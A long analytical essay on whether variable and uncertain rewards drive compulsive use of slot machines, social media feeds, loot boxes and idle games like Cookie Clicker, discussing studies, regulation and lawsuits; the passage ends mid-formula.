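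Disguised losses may also deepen the absorption. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (2018) describes them as making play smoother. Kruger, Dixon and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect*, define dark flow as a pleasurable but harmful state in which the game completely absorbs the player. But absorption can't depend on disguised losses alone, since Mollie and Sharon both played video poker, a card game.

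Schüll's interviews are strong evidence of what the experience is like but weaker evidence of what causes it. People don't always know why they do things, and those who have lost a great deal may prefer an explanation in which the money never mattered. Her interviewees also include many of the heaviest players in a city full of machines. But their accounts match their behavior, since people playing for money would be unlikely to put every win back into the machine.

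### Is uncertainty the active ingredient?

Zack and colleagues see uncertainty about reward as the core of gambling addiction. They also argue that finding out the result is valuable in itself, and a slot machine offers a new result every few seconds. But Schüll's players describe something close to a refuge from uncertainty.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they refer to different things. Sharon can't predict how the next hand will turn out, but she can predict that another will follow and that nothing else will be asked of her. Small uncertainties that are quickly settled might even hold a player's attention and keep other worries out. The accounts may also describe different stages of a player's gambling, since Mollie began with the excitement of winning and ended with the zone.

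Myles and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred multi-line games with disguised losses to games without them. This preference doesn't settle whether uncertainty attracts players. Spreading a bet over 20 lines makes the amount returned far less variable, which seems to count against uncertainty as the explanation. But it also raises the chance of any payout from 3% to 48%, close to the 50% at which the dopamine neurons in Fiorillo's study ramped up the most.

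A better experiment would vary uncertainty and rhythm separately. Heavy players could try a machine that shows each payout before they press the button but keeps the usual payouts, pace, lights and sounds. They could also try an ordinary machine that pauses at irregular moments. If uncertainty keeps them playing, they should soon abandon the first machine but continue with the second despite the pauses. If they want absorption, they should do the reverse. If they abandon both, absorption probably needs some uncertainty to sustain it.

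Casino records could offer a rougher test. After a large enough win, a machine locks until an attendant comes to pay by hand. Such a win is the ideal result for someone playing for uncertain rewards, but it interrupts someone playing to stay in the zone. If heavy players move straight to another machine without waiting to be paid, that would be strong evidence that they weren't playing for the prize.

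### Rules on speed and celebration

In October 2021, the Gambling Commission, which regulates gambling in Great Britain, set a minimum of 2.5 seconds per spin for online slots. It also banned automatic play, features that speed up the game, and sounds or images that celebrate a return no larger than the stake. In January 2025, it introduced similar rules for other online casino games, including a minimum of five seconds per game. Germany requires online slots to take at least five seconds per spin on average and limits the stake to €1.

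At the British limit for slots of 2.5 seconds a spin, a player can still make 1,440 spins an hour. Betting $1 a spin on a machine that keeps 10% of bets, they would lose $144 an hour on average. A five-second minimum halves both figures. The machines Schüll describes already took three to four seconds a spin, so the British limit for slots would not have slowed them. It mainly affects the fastest online games.

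The Gambling Commission reported that play became less intense after the 2021 changes, with no sign that players were staking more to compensate. It introduced the rules together, so we can't tell from this result whether the speed limit, the ban on automatic play or the ban on false celebrations caused the drop.

Laboratory work suggests that sound affects whether players recognise a disguised loss. In *Using Sound to Unmask Losses Disguised as Wins in Multiline Slot Machines*, Dixon, Collins and colleagues (2015) varied the sound that followed these losses in an experiment with 157 people. With the usual winning sounds, most players classed the outcomes as wins and overestimated how often they had won. Most recognised them as losses when a negative sound played, and their estimates were much more accurate. The British rule removes the winning sound without adding a negative one, so its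 effect may be weaker.

Explaining disguised losses to players also helps. In an experiment by Graydon and colleagues (2017), people who watched a short animation about them estimated their win rate more accurately after playing than people who watched an unrelated one. The University of Waterloo's *When new players learn slot-machine tricks, they avoid gambling addiction* presents the video as a way for novices to avoid gambling problems. A better estimate may well put off a beginner who thinks the machine is generous, but it is less likely to help someone like Mollie, who already knew her chances and kept playing.

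## Social media feeds and loot boxes

Social media apps and many video games also offer rewards that vary, usually without requiring a bet. An endless feed shows another post or video each time the user swipes. Pull-to-refresh lets the user check for new content by dragging the screen down. Notifications report likes and messages, sometimes well after other people sent them. A loot box is a package of virtual items that a player buys or earns without knowing what is inside.

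### What varies and when the user finds out

UBC's Centre for Gambling Research, summarising the review by Zack and colleagues, notes that a reward can be uncertain in several ways at once. People may not know whether a reward will come, how large it will be, when it will arrive or which of many prizes they will get. The Centre adds that uncertainty has much less effect if it is never resolved. Digital products differ a good deal in how soon and how often they resolve it.

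| Activity | What is uncertain | When the user finds out | Outcomes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a slot machine | Whether it pays and how much | Within seconds | About 1,000 |
| Watching 15-second clips | How good the next clip is | Just after the swipe | 240, or more with skipping |
| Opening loot boxes | Which item is inside | Seconds after paying | As many as the player buys |
| Posting a photo | How many likes it gets | Over hours or days | Far fewer than one |

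Scrolling resembles a ratio schedule, because every swipe brings another clip and faster swiping brings more of them. Checking for likes is closer to an interval schedule, because likes arrive when other people give them, however often the user looks. Suppose a post attracts an average of two likes an hour, at random. Someone who checks once an hour finds at least one new like 86% of the time, compared with half the time for someone who checks every 21 minutes and 15% for someone who checks every five minutes. Checking more often therefore makes each check less likely to be rewarded, even if the app wasn't designed to make likes unpredictable.

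An app could make the number of likes per check vary more by holding likes back. If it released them six at a time, at random moments, a user who checked every 20 minutes would still find 0.67 likes per check on average. But the user would find likes on 11% of checks instead of 49%, and the standard deviation would rise from 0.8 likes to 2.

A feed that shows only friends' posts also works like an interval schedule, since refreshing it can't make friends post more. Personalised recommendations turn it into a ratio schedule if the app can always find another stranger's video, because every refresh then brings something new. Judging by Ferster and Skinner's pigeons, this change alone should make people refresh faster, whether or not they are drawn to unpredictability.

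### Advice to designers

In 2012 Nir Eyal, who had worked in advertising and video games, told companies how to use variable rewards in a post on his blog, Nir and Far, titled *Variable Rewards: Want To Hook Users? Drive Them Crazy*. He described rewards of the tribe, such as likes and other signs of acceptance; rewards of the hunt, such as bargains and information; and rewards of the self, such as mastery and pleasant sensations. He wrote that variable rewards keep the brain occupied, "removing its defenses", and so give companies a chance to plant new habits. He also said that understanding this would help people build products aligned with users' interests.

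The post is evidence of at least one adviser's intent, but poor evidence that the method works. Eyal relied on a loose account of Skinner's research in which mice pressed levers for treats of random size. His claim about habits also conflicts with van Timmeren and Clark's suggestion that surprises may hinder habits by keeping attention on the task.

He made a more useful observation about email, writing that people struggle to stop checking it while some of it is unopened, but lose interest once they have opened everything and the mystery has gone. Users of an endless feed never reach that point because there are always more posts to see.

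Evidence about particular companies has come mainly from lawsuits. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, reports that the US states suing Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, relied heavily on the company's internal research and messages, which showed that Meta understood the risks its design choices posed to minors. This doesn't mean that Meta wanted to harm them, but it makes it harder to argue that the effects were a surprise.

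### How a feed differs from a slot machine

Unlike a slot machine, whose odds stay the same, a feed keeps changing. Suppose a user's enjoyment of each clip equals a current level plus random noise with a variance of 1, and the level drifts between clips with a variance of 0.5. If the noise and drift are both normally distributed, the variance of an ideal learner's estimate of the level settles into a cycle. It is 1 before each clip, watching the clip reduces it to 0.5, and the drift then brings it back to 1.

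Each clip therefore gives the learner half a bit of information about the current level, however many clips it has already seen. On the imaginary slot machine, each play gives only about 0.007 bits after a hundred plays. Yet the learner never gets better at predicting clips, because its average squared error stays at 2. An agent therefore has a reason to stay with this feed if it seeks information, but not if it seeks learning progress.

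Whether this makes the feed an exploit depends on what the information can be used for. Someone following reports of an approaching storm is also tracking something that keeps changing, and may be safer as a result. Information about what an app is likely to show next has few uses apart from scrolling.

The system that selects the clips also learns from what the user watches and skips, so it can switch to football when the user tires of cooking videos. The user must then learn again which clips are worth watching. Like a slot machine, a feed keeps producing new outcomes, but it can also change what the user has to predict.

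A feed that keeps improving can produce reward prediction errors that are positive on average, which a slot machine can't do for an unbiased learner. If each clip is 0.01 more rewarding than the last and the user's learning rate is 0.1, the user's estimate of the reward, V, lags behind, and the error averages +0.1. Each error changes V by a tenth of the error's size, so the errors over any period add up to ten times the change in V. They can stay positive on average only while V keeps rising, and here V rises because the clips really are getting more rewarding. The total error is therefore limited by how much the clips improve, whereas the total in Redish's model of drugs has no such limit.

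Users can also skip what they don't like. Suppose every clip in one feed lasts 20 seconds and gives 1 unit of enjoyment per second. In another feed, the clips are just as long, but half give 2 units per second and the rest give none. The average clip is equally good in both feeds if watched in full. But if users can spot and skip a bad clip within two seconds, the second feed gives an average of 40 units every 22 seconds, or about 1.8 per second, so a person who only wanted enjoyment would choose it. Because gamblers can't skip losing spins, preferring an unpredictable feed is weaker evidence of an exploit than preferring an unpredictable slot machine.

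### Posting for likes

Manuali analyses posting and scrolling separately, because most people mainly scroll. Posting has uncertain rewards, since nobody knows how many likes a post will get. For scrolling, he instead emphasises eye-catching icons and short waits between rewards. He compares split-screen clips, which show two videos at once, to the extra paylines on a slot machine.

Manuali argues that the structure of social media must matter because people keep scrolling through content that is dull or upsetting. But they may scroll through upsetting news because it is worth knowing, and through dull clips to get to good ones.

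According to the theory of incentive hope, uncertainty about a reward makes an animal pursue it harder but doesn't make the animal seek out uncertain situations. If the theory applies to likes on social media, uncertainty might make someone who already posts try harder, but it wouldn't explain why they started posting.

The largest test of whether likes work as rewards comes from Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*. They analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They borrowed a model of how fast a rat should press a lever. Posting again quickly takes effort, while waiting means missing out on likes. In a simple version, the net reward from a post is

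R − C/τ − R̄τ

where R is the number of likes, τ is the time since the last post, C measures the cost of effort and R̄ is the average rate of reward. The best gap between posts is then √(C/R̄), so doubling the average rate shortens it by 29%. The people in the model find a good gap by trial and error, using reward prediction errors.

This model described about 70% of the Instagram users better than one in which likes had no effect. When a user's estimated reward rate was high, the gap before the next post was about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter. On the three forums, the gaps were 8%, 16% and 18% shorter. Something else, such as a burst of enthusiasm for the site, might have increased both likes and posting, so Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment. They had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes and controlled how many likes each post received. People waited about 11% longer between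 posts when they got 0 to 9 likes per post than when they got 10 to 19.

Lindström and colleagues show that likes act as rewards, but not that unpredictable likes motivate people more than predictable ones. They nonetheless conclude that their results support the popular picture of social media as a Skinner box. Their formula uses the average rate of reward but not its spread, so it predicts that someone who gets 10 likes every time will post as often as someone who gets 0 or 20 at random. The experiment didn't vary the spread either, since the number of likes in both conditions was equally likely to be any of ten consecutive numbers. Relative to the average, likes were more predictable in the condition where people posted faster.

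A simple change to the experiment could test whether variability itself matters. One group would get exactly 10 likes for every post, while another would get anything from 0 to 20, averaging 10. If variability matters, the second group should post faster or keep posting for longer.

A later study suggests that likes only partly explain posting. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) fitted seven models to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined reward learning with habit, meaning a tendency to keep posting at the recent pace whatever the response. This is a looser definition of habit than van Timmeren and Clark's. People who posted more often showed more signs of habit, so unpredictable likes may influence them less.

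Turner and colleagues also tested whether people give good surprises too much weight, by comparing models with a single learning rate for pleasant and unpleasant surprises to models with separate rates. A model with separate rates fitted best in their first sample, but a model with a single rate fitted better in the second, larger sample, for which they had registered their plan in advance. They conclude that there is little evidence of a bias. Most users also got very little reward, with the median user averaging only about one like per post.

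### Wanting TikTok

The *International Classification of Diseases* includes gambling disorder and gaming disorder, but no major diagnostic manual recognises social media addiction. In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok affects people as addictive drugs do. In their first experiment, 95 people repeatedly chose whether to work for time on TikTok or Netflix, with the effort required adjusted to each person's ability. The researchers estimated each person's general willingness to work, independent of the size of the reward or the effort, and used it as a measure of wanting.

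People wanted TikTok about as much as Netflix, but liked it less. The evidence for equal wanting was weak, since the data were only about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. A second experiment included 122 people who said they were addicted to TikTok and 113 who did not. The first group showed no sign of wanting TikTok more, though this evidence was weaker still.

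Gunschera and colleagues see the results as a challenge to the idea that problematic social media use resembles drug addiction in the brain. Incentive sensitisation predicts extra wanting. The gap between wanting and liking was wider for TikTok than for Netflix, but only because people liked TikTok less. The gap was also unrelated to how addicted people said they were.

TikTok could still be an exploit despite this result, because people who work just as hard for something they enjoy less may be responding to something other than enjoyment. The measure of wanting may also be too crude. In the second experiment, the researchers sometimes removed the colour and sound from TikTok, and people enjoyed it far less, but their measured wanting hardly changed. Either wanting was independent of enjoyment, or the measure couldn't detect a change in wanting.

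The comparison with Netflix also can't isolate the effect of unpredictability, because the two services differ in other ways, such as the length of their videos. A better experiment would keep the clips, their order and their timing the same, but tell some people before each clip how much they were likely to enjoy it. If uncertainty keeps people scrolling, those people should stop sooner than the others.

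### Loot boxes

Loot boxes are more like slot machines than feeds are, because players often pay for each one. Suppose a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing the item a player wants. The player will need 100 boxes on average, which cost $200. But 37% of players will still not have the item after 100 boxes, and 5% will not have it after 300. If the game guarantees the item by the hundredth box, the average falls to 63 boxes. Each losing box then also brings the player closer to a certain win, which is never true on an ordinary slot machine.

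Each new item in a collection is harder to get than the last. If a set has ten equally likely items, the first box always contains something new, but the last missing item takes another ten boxes on average. The whole set takes about 29 boxes on average. A player who has just found the ninth item has typically opened only about two-thirds of that number.

The amount a player spends on loot boxes isn't enough to show that the boxes exploit them, since the item may be worth a great deal to the player. The game could also offer the item at a fixed price equal to the average cost of winning it, say $200. A player who would never pay that price, yet spends more than that on boxes, would be showing something like the behaviour that Paglieri and colleagues look for in rats. One such case would be weak evidence of exploitation, because even a sensible player might buy a few boxes as a cheap gamble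 and then think, at each step, that a few more were worth the price.

Most of the evidence about real players is correlational. *A taxonomy of technology design features that promote potentially addictive online behaviours*, a 2023 review by Flayelle, Brevers and colleagues, reports that people who spend more on loot boxes tend to have more symptoms of both problem gambling and problem gaming. Loot boxes might cause these problems, people who already have gambling problems might be drawn to loot boxes, or impulsive people might be prone to both. Flayelle and colleagues acknowledge that research on game design relies on studies that measure people only once, which can't show how problems develop or whether a particular feature contributes to them.

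The review also reports that novel rewards and surprise mechanics tend to increase either enjoyment or playing time. Players benefit if they stay longer because the game is more fun, but may not if they stay longer without enjoying it more.

Manuali argues that uncertain rewards are addictive in themselves, using the example of gacha games, in which players pay for a chance to win characters or equipment. He says that other kinds of game mix uncertainty with quests and levels, while chance is the essential feature of gacha games. But players also want particular characters, and they may put up with chance because the game offers no other way to get them. So we can't tell from the popularity of these games whether players are attracted by the prizes or by the uncertainty.

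### Courts and regulators

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. In June the judge refused to order a new trial. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies filed notices of appeal in July.

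A 1996 law known as Section 230 shields companies from liability for what other people post, and the woman's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay. The defence repeatedly questioned whether the case strayed into matters the law protects, so the issue may well matter on appeal. Design and content are hard to separate in a personalised feed, because a recommendation system mainly decides which content people see. Manuali, who also separates structure from content, admits that the distinction is rough.

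In August, Meta settled with 47 states, Washington DC and several territories about a week into a federal trial in Oakland. The states had accused it of using infinite scroll, notifications and recommendation algorithms to maximise the time children spent on its apps. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), the judge entered the agreement as a consent judgment. Meta has six months to change its products and will pay up to $17.2 billion over ten years. According to EPIC, about 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar restrictions and making their own payments.

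By default, teenagers will get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours and show a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling (Fortune, 2026). It must hide like counts by default and offer a feed that isn't personalised.

Most of these rules limit how long or how often teenagers use the apps but don't make the feed less variable. In two hours a day, a teenager can still watch 480 clips of 15 seconds each. Hiding like counts comes closest to removing a variable reward. Techopedia quotes a critic who considers the settlement a major win for Meta, because the states had gone to trial demanding the removal of infinite scroll and autoplay.

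The settlement could still produce useful evidence. Florida is not part of it, so if Meta keeps the old design there, researchers could compare teenagers there with those in neighbouring states. They would learn whether the changes work as a whole, but not which ones matter.

TechSpot reports that New Mexico won $942 million from Meta at trial, a result the company is challenging, and that Texas negotiated a separate $1 billion settlement. A second Los Angeles trial began in October with two teenage plaintiffs. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with both, leaving Snapchat's owner, Snap, as the only defendant. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. Settlements avoid a ruling on whether the products are addictive, and the March verdict concerned negligence toward one person. None of these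 outcomes establishes whether variable rewards caused the harm.

In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations, breached the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. TikTok can respond before any final decision.

Regulators and courts have disagreed about whether loot boxes count as gambling. Belgium's gambling regulator concluded in 2018 that paid loot boxes in several popular games broke the country's gambling law. The Dutch regulator fined Electronic Arts €10 million over packs of random players in its FIFA football games, but the country's highest administrative court cancelled the fine in 2022. The court reasoned that the packs were part of a larger game of skill and not a separate game of chance.

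## Idle games and manufactured progress

Idle games have little of the unpredictability found in slot machines, feeds and loot boxes. In *Cookie Clicker* (2013), the player produces a cookie with every click on a large cookie. Cookies buy upgrades that make each click worth more or produce cookies automatically, so the game soon runs without any clicking. The player can't lose. Idle games have still been commercially successful, which is hard to explain by uncertain rewards alone. One explanation is that people enjoy the feeling of speeding up, whether or not they are getting better at anything.

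### Why falling error might feel good

That explanation comes from predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and reduces the resulting errors, either by changing its predictions or by acting on the world. The theory treats goals as predictions too. A hungry person predicts being fed, and eating reduces the error. "Error" therefore covers both mistaken forecasts and unmet goals.

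Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, linked error to feeling with a formula. They start from free energy, F, a quantity that is never smaller than surprise and that amounts to prediction error under simple assumptions. The pleasantness, or valence, of a moment is

valence = −dF/dt

so a moment is pleasant if free energy is falling and unpleasant if it is rising. They call it hope when free energy falls faster and faster, and happiness when it falls more and more slowly. The matching kinds of rise are fear and unhappiness. In their model, bad feelings also make the agent learn faster, because rising error suggests that the world has changed.

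Van de Cruys notices a problem with this. People walking down a street are constantly reducing small errors of movement and balance, yet they feel little about it. Following the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, he suggests that people learn to expect a certain rate of improvement and feel something only when the actual rate differs. If s is the speed at which error falls and E is the expected speed, a simple version is

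feeling = s − E

E ← E + β(s − E)

where β sets how quickly the expectation adapts. This is Rescorla and Wagner's rule applied to the speed of improvement instead of to reward.

Suppose someone learning to type starts at 40 mistakes a page and makes two fewer each day. If they expect no improvement at first and β is 0.2, the feeling is +2 on the first day, +1.6 on the second and only about +0.2 on the eleventh. If they make only one fewer mistake on the twelfth day, the feeling drops to about −0.8, although their typing is still getting better.

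Joffily and Coricelli's formula predicts that the twelfth day will be pleasant, because error is still falling. Most skills improve quickly at first and then slowly, so the two versions of the theory make different predictions about one of the most common experiences in learning.

To feel +2 every day, the typist would have to improve by 2 mistakes on the first day, 2.4 on the second, 2.8 on the third and so on, and would run out of mistakes on the eleventh day. Real learning can't speed up for long, so people who want this feeling have to keep finding new things to learn. *Surfing uncertainty with screams* (Miller, White and Scrivner, 2024) calls such agents "slope-chasers".

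### Addiction as misplaced confidence

In *Embodying addiction*, Miller, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2020) argue that drugs give users false feedback that they are coping well with their surroundings. *The Entangled Predictive Brain* (Miller, 2018) contains an earlier version of the argument. In this account, dopamine adjusts a person's confidence that a course of action will lead where they expect, which the theory calls precision. An action that reduces error faster than expected feels good and makes the person more confident in it. For example, someone who finds a long-sought book in a second-hand shop will probably go back there.

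A drug raises dopamine directly, so each dose registers as an unexpected success even though it solves none of the user's problems. The user grows more confident in taking the drug, loses interest in other activities, and comes to expect rapid relief. Miller describes craving as a tension that the user can resolve only by finding and taking the drug.

Miller considers the objection that a person who organises their whole life around a drug, and becomes very good at it, might be reducing error successfully. He replies that the relief lasts only as long as the drug does. Meanwhile, errors grow elsewhere, because people also expect to keep their health, relationships and possessions.

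He also points to American soldiers in Vietnam, whose high rate of heroin addiction fell back to normal after they came home. He thinks home gave them better ways to reduce error. But they had also left behind their heroin supply and the places where they used it, so many other theories predict the same result.

Miller extends the account of drug addiction to gambling, video games, shopping and work. This is difficult because the account, like Redish's model, relies heavily on the drug's direct effect on dopamine. Without that effect, expectations should catch up with rewards and the good feeling should fade. An idle game might prevent this by making progress accelerate.

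### Cookie Clicker

Deterding, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering uncertainty*, argue that idle games are a puzzle for the usual theories of why games are fun. Many designers aim for challenges that a player has about an even chance of beating. The psychologist John Atkinson gave a reason for this in a formula for the appeal of a task:

appeal = M × P × (1 − P)

where M is the person's desire to succeed and P is the chance of success. The last factor is there because success at a hard task is worth more. With M at 1, appeal is 0.25 when success is a coin toss, 0.09 when it is 90% likely and zero when it is certain. *Cookie Clicker* should therefore have no appeal at all. Theories based on feeling competent also struggle, because the game takes no skill and continues while the player is away.

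Deterding and colleagues think players enjoy progressing faster than they expected. Many upgrades multiply output instead of adding to it, so production grows exponentially, whereas people generally expect linear improvement. The table shows an imaginary game in which each upgrade doubles output. One player expects every upgrade to add as much as the first one did. Another predicts each new output by extending a straight line through the last two.

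| Upgrades bought | Cookies per second | Expected from the first gain | Expected from the last two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 768 |

The second player keeps correcting the forecast, but output is still a third higher than expected every time. If each upgrade multiplies output by g, the ratio of actual to expected output is g²/(2g − 1). This is 1.33 for doubling but only about 1.01 for a 10% increase, so output far exceeds the forecast only when the jumps are large.

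A player who notices the doubling will expect 64 after 32 and get no surprise. Deterding and colleagues support their claim about straight lines with experiments from 1979 in which people misjudged exponential growth. But people who forecast badly at first may still learn the pattern after dozens of upgrades, especially as *Cookie Clicker* usually tells them what an upgrade does before they buy it. Deterding and colleagues also say that players set themselves goals such as reaching a new order of magnitude. A player who counts digits sees steady growth, because doubling adds a digit about every 3.3 upgrades.

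What players count as progress also matters. Suppose the first upgrade costs 60 cookies, which takes a minute to earn at one cookie per second, and each later upgrade costs 2.2 times as much as the one before. After ten upgrades, output has risen about a thousandfold, but the wait for the next upgrade has grown to 2.6 minutes. The player now earns cookies far faster but buys upgrades more slowly. We can't predict from the theory which of these changes the player will feel.

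### Progress that comes from the game

Deterding and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't immediately distinguish a player who has improved from a game that has sped things up. Their example is the flower in *Super Mario Bros.*, which lets Mario shoot enemies from a distance. The player gets through the level more easily without becoming more skilful.

This is why someone can fake progress without using chance. A runner can learn from a stopwatch because the track stays the same length. In an idle game, results depend on both the player and the equipment:

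output = clicks per second × cookies per click

A player who clicks five times a second at one cookie per click makes 5 cookies a second. After upgrades raise each click to 1,000 cookies, the same clicking makes 5,000 a second. A motivation system that responds only to results reacts to this increase as it would if the player had learned to play better.

A slot machine needs chance because a learner would soon predict a regular payout, and the errors would stop. An idle game can instead keep raising the rate of progress. There is also no natural limit like the typist's last mistake, because the designer can always add another upgrade and a bigger number costs nothing to display. (The usual computer format for very large numbers overflows after 1,024 doublings from one, but programmers can get round that.)

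Some of the progress may be real. Some players try to work out which upgrades to buy, and in what order, to grow as fast as possible. If someone takes ten hours to reach a million cookies and only eight after starting again from nothing, they have probably learned something. Deterding and colleagues doubt that most people play this way.

A small change to the display would test how much the growing numbers matter. After each upgrade, one version of the game could exchange all the player's cookies for a new currency, so that output always read 100 per second. It would convert prices at the same rate, so every choice and wait would stay the same. If people played the ordinary version longer, the larger numbers themselves would be motivating them.

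Idle games might still help their players. Deterding and colleagues suggest that the games may especially attract people whose lives are unstable or frustrating, because these people expect little progress, so a game that reliably provides it could improve their mood. They cite reviews suggesting that easy video games can help with stress and low mood. A player who wants to feel better and does is probably not being exploited.

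Zack and colleagues ask why gambling and video games seem potentially addictive when other pleasures, such as a warm bath, do not. Their answer for gambling is uncertainty about reward. Idle games also complicate this view, because they hold people's interest with almost no uncertainty. They aren't a direct counterexample, though, since a game can be popular without being addictive.

### Gambling, where there is nothing to get better at

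The game designer Raph Koster has a similar theory that fun is the brain's response to learning new patterns. In *New paper applies predictive processing to "what is fun?"*, he welcomed the work by Deterding and colleagues but wrote that he would "love to see slot machines explained". A slot machine doesn't speed up as an idle game does, and it gives someone who seeks learning progress no reason to stay.

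Gamblers might feel they are making progress because they see patterns that aren't there. *The Influence of Initial Beliefs on Judgments of Probability* contrasts slot machines with dice. A die visibly has six equal sides, but a slot machine hides how many symbols are on each reel and how the program picks the result, so it is easier to keep believing in a pattern. According to the University of Cologne, virtual machines are suspected of encouraging false beliefs about influencing the outcome even more than mechanical ones do.

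False patterns are easy to find. Suppose a machine pays something on half its spins, and a player compares 50 unrelated rules with the last eight spins. There is an 83% chance that at least one rule fits seven or more of those spins. Finding that rule feels like a discovery, because the player seems to have gone from being wrong half the time to being wrong at most one time in eight. But the rule does no better than chance on new spins, so the player is soon wrong about half the time again. The sense of progress lasts only if the player forgets the failures or explains them away.

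Redish's model shows how they might do that by treating losses as belonging to a different situation. Paglieri and colleagues add that the feeling of having almost won, like a big win, could create the false expectation. In *Heads, I win*, Arstila, Tuominen and Uusitalo (2023) also trace the problem to what gamblers believe beforehand, and argue that gambling is rational from the gambler's point of view. This probably describes many players, but it doesn't fit Mollie, the video poker player who knew her chances and kept playing.

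Settling a small uncertainty may be enough to make each spin rewarding. Van de Cruys describes an experiment by Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka in which monkeys worked for a cue that told them what reward was coming, although the cue couldn't change the reward. They chose the informative cue more consistently than monkeys usually choose a likely reward over an unlikely one. Some of their dopamine neurons responded to the information much as they respond to reward.

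The monkeys, however, were resolving an uncertainty they already had, whereas gamblers pay to create a new one. On Joffily and Coricelli's formula, the rise in uncertainty at the start of a spin should feel as bad overall as the fall at the end feels good. Each spin also removes about the same amount of uncertainty in about the same time, so if expected rates matter, the player should get used to that rate and feel nothing.

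Gamblers may judge the rate against the rest of their lives rather than against earlier spins. Sharon, who found a certainty at the machines that she missed elsewhere, might be making that comparison. But it is unclear why her expectations of the machine wouldn't adjust after years of play, since the theory relies on such adjustment to explain why people get bored with other games.

Arstila suggests in *Flow in (problem) gambling* that flow motivates most gamblers, and that a sense of ease comes first and leads to absorption. This fits Schüll's interviews better than the idea that players are making progress. It also makes learning less important, because anyone can learn to press a button in the first minute, yet heavy players continue for hours.

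### Can the theory be wrong?

The theory explains an unusually wide range of pleasures, from *Cookie Clicker*, where success is certain, to games like *Dark Souls*, where players die over and over. Deterding and colleagues argue that players of these harder games expect to fail, so even small improvements exceed their expectations. One player who spent six hours trying to beat a single opponent described the satisfaction of finally winning as unmatched. Miller, White and Scrivner apply the same reasoning to horror films, which let viewers practise dealing with fear.

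In each case, the theorists infer people's expectations from their enjoyment. If a game is fun, they reason, its players must have been doing better than expected at something, such as winning, learning an enemy's movements or finding out what a button does. There are so many possibilities that this explanation could fit almost any popular activity.

Deterding and colleagues reply that predictive processing has a mathematical form, which researchers can use to simulate players and compare the results with real behaviour. They omit the mathematics from their paper to make it easier to follow. They also accept that most other theories based on learning progress explain uncertain success about as well, so their theory's ability to explain these games gives little reason to prefer it.

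The theory makes testable predictions if researchers measure expectations separately. The same improvement should feel better to someone who expected less, and steady improvement should gradually stop feeling good. People should also quit when they no longer expect progress, not simply because they keep failing. A survey of players of *Dark Souls*-style games by Petralito and colleagues (2017) gives some support. Players most often reported difficulty and failure, but learning and improvement best predicted good feelings.

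Van de Cruys cites a more controlled test by Schouppe and colleagues (2014). They used the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that may spell a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. People found the mismatched words unpleasant, but solving them led to more positive feelings than solving matching ones. This fits the idea that removing an error feels good. It also fits reward prediction error, since a correct answer to a hard problem is less expected and so a better surprise.

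Other evidence fits the error-driven account less well. The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci wanted to show that some failure can be motivating, but they acknowledged in 2017 that in most studies, motivation rises when feedback makes people feel competent and falls when it makes them feel incompetent. This suggests that people like doing well, whether or not they are doing better than they expected.

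A stricter test would remove the reward. People could learn to predict a sequence with no payment or score, while researchers control how quickly it becomes predictable and regularly ask them how they feel. If their predictions keep improving, but more slowly, Joffily and Coricelli's formula predicts that they will still feel good, while the version with expected rates predicts that they will feel worse.

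## Laboratory tests of whether people are drawn to noise

If people enjoy seeing their prediction errors fall, they should lose interest in anything random, where errors never fall for long. If they enjoy surprise itself, they should stay interested. Slot machine play can't show which is true, because the machines also pay money. Psychologists have therefore built games in which one part is random noise and players can leave that part whenever they like.

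### Four families of monsters

Ten and colleagues gave 382 people an online guessing game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and then learned the answer. In three families, a rule linked a monster's looks to the food it liked. For example, monsters with a big flame might like fries and those with a small flame might like salad. In the fourth, the program picked the food at random every time, so the same monster could like fries on one turn and salad on the next. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 turns in which they could choose any family. Each player earned a dollar, however well they guessed.

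The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as possible about all four families, because a test would follow. The other 186 could choose families for any reason.

| What decided the food | Share of turns, preparing for a test | Share of turns, free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| The only feature that varied | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One of two features that varied | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features in combination | 23.2% | 22.2% |
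| Chance | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The free players neither sought out nor avoided the random family, since their 23.4% is not reliably different from the 25% of an even split. People preparing for the test spent about 92 turns on it, but that doesn't mean they liked it. They expected questions on all four families, so they had good reason to practise the one they were worst at. The instructions said only that a monster's appearance might predict its food, which left open the possibility that there was a pattern to learn.

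The random family was also where players kept making mistakes after working out the rest. The 52 free players who mastered all three rules (at least 13 right out of 15) too favoured the hardest rule and the random family. They had to use all 250 turns, so their main alternative was to practise something they could already do.

### How progress can explain these choices

Ten and colleagues modelled the appeal of each family to each player as

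appeal = a × success + b × progress

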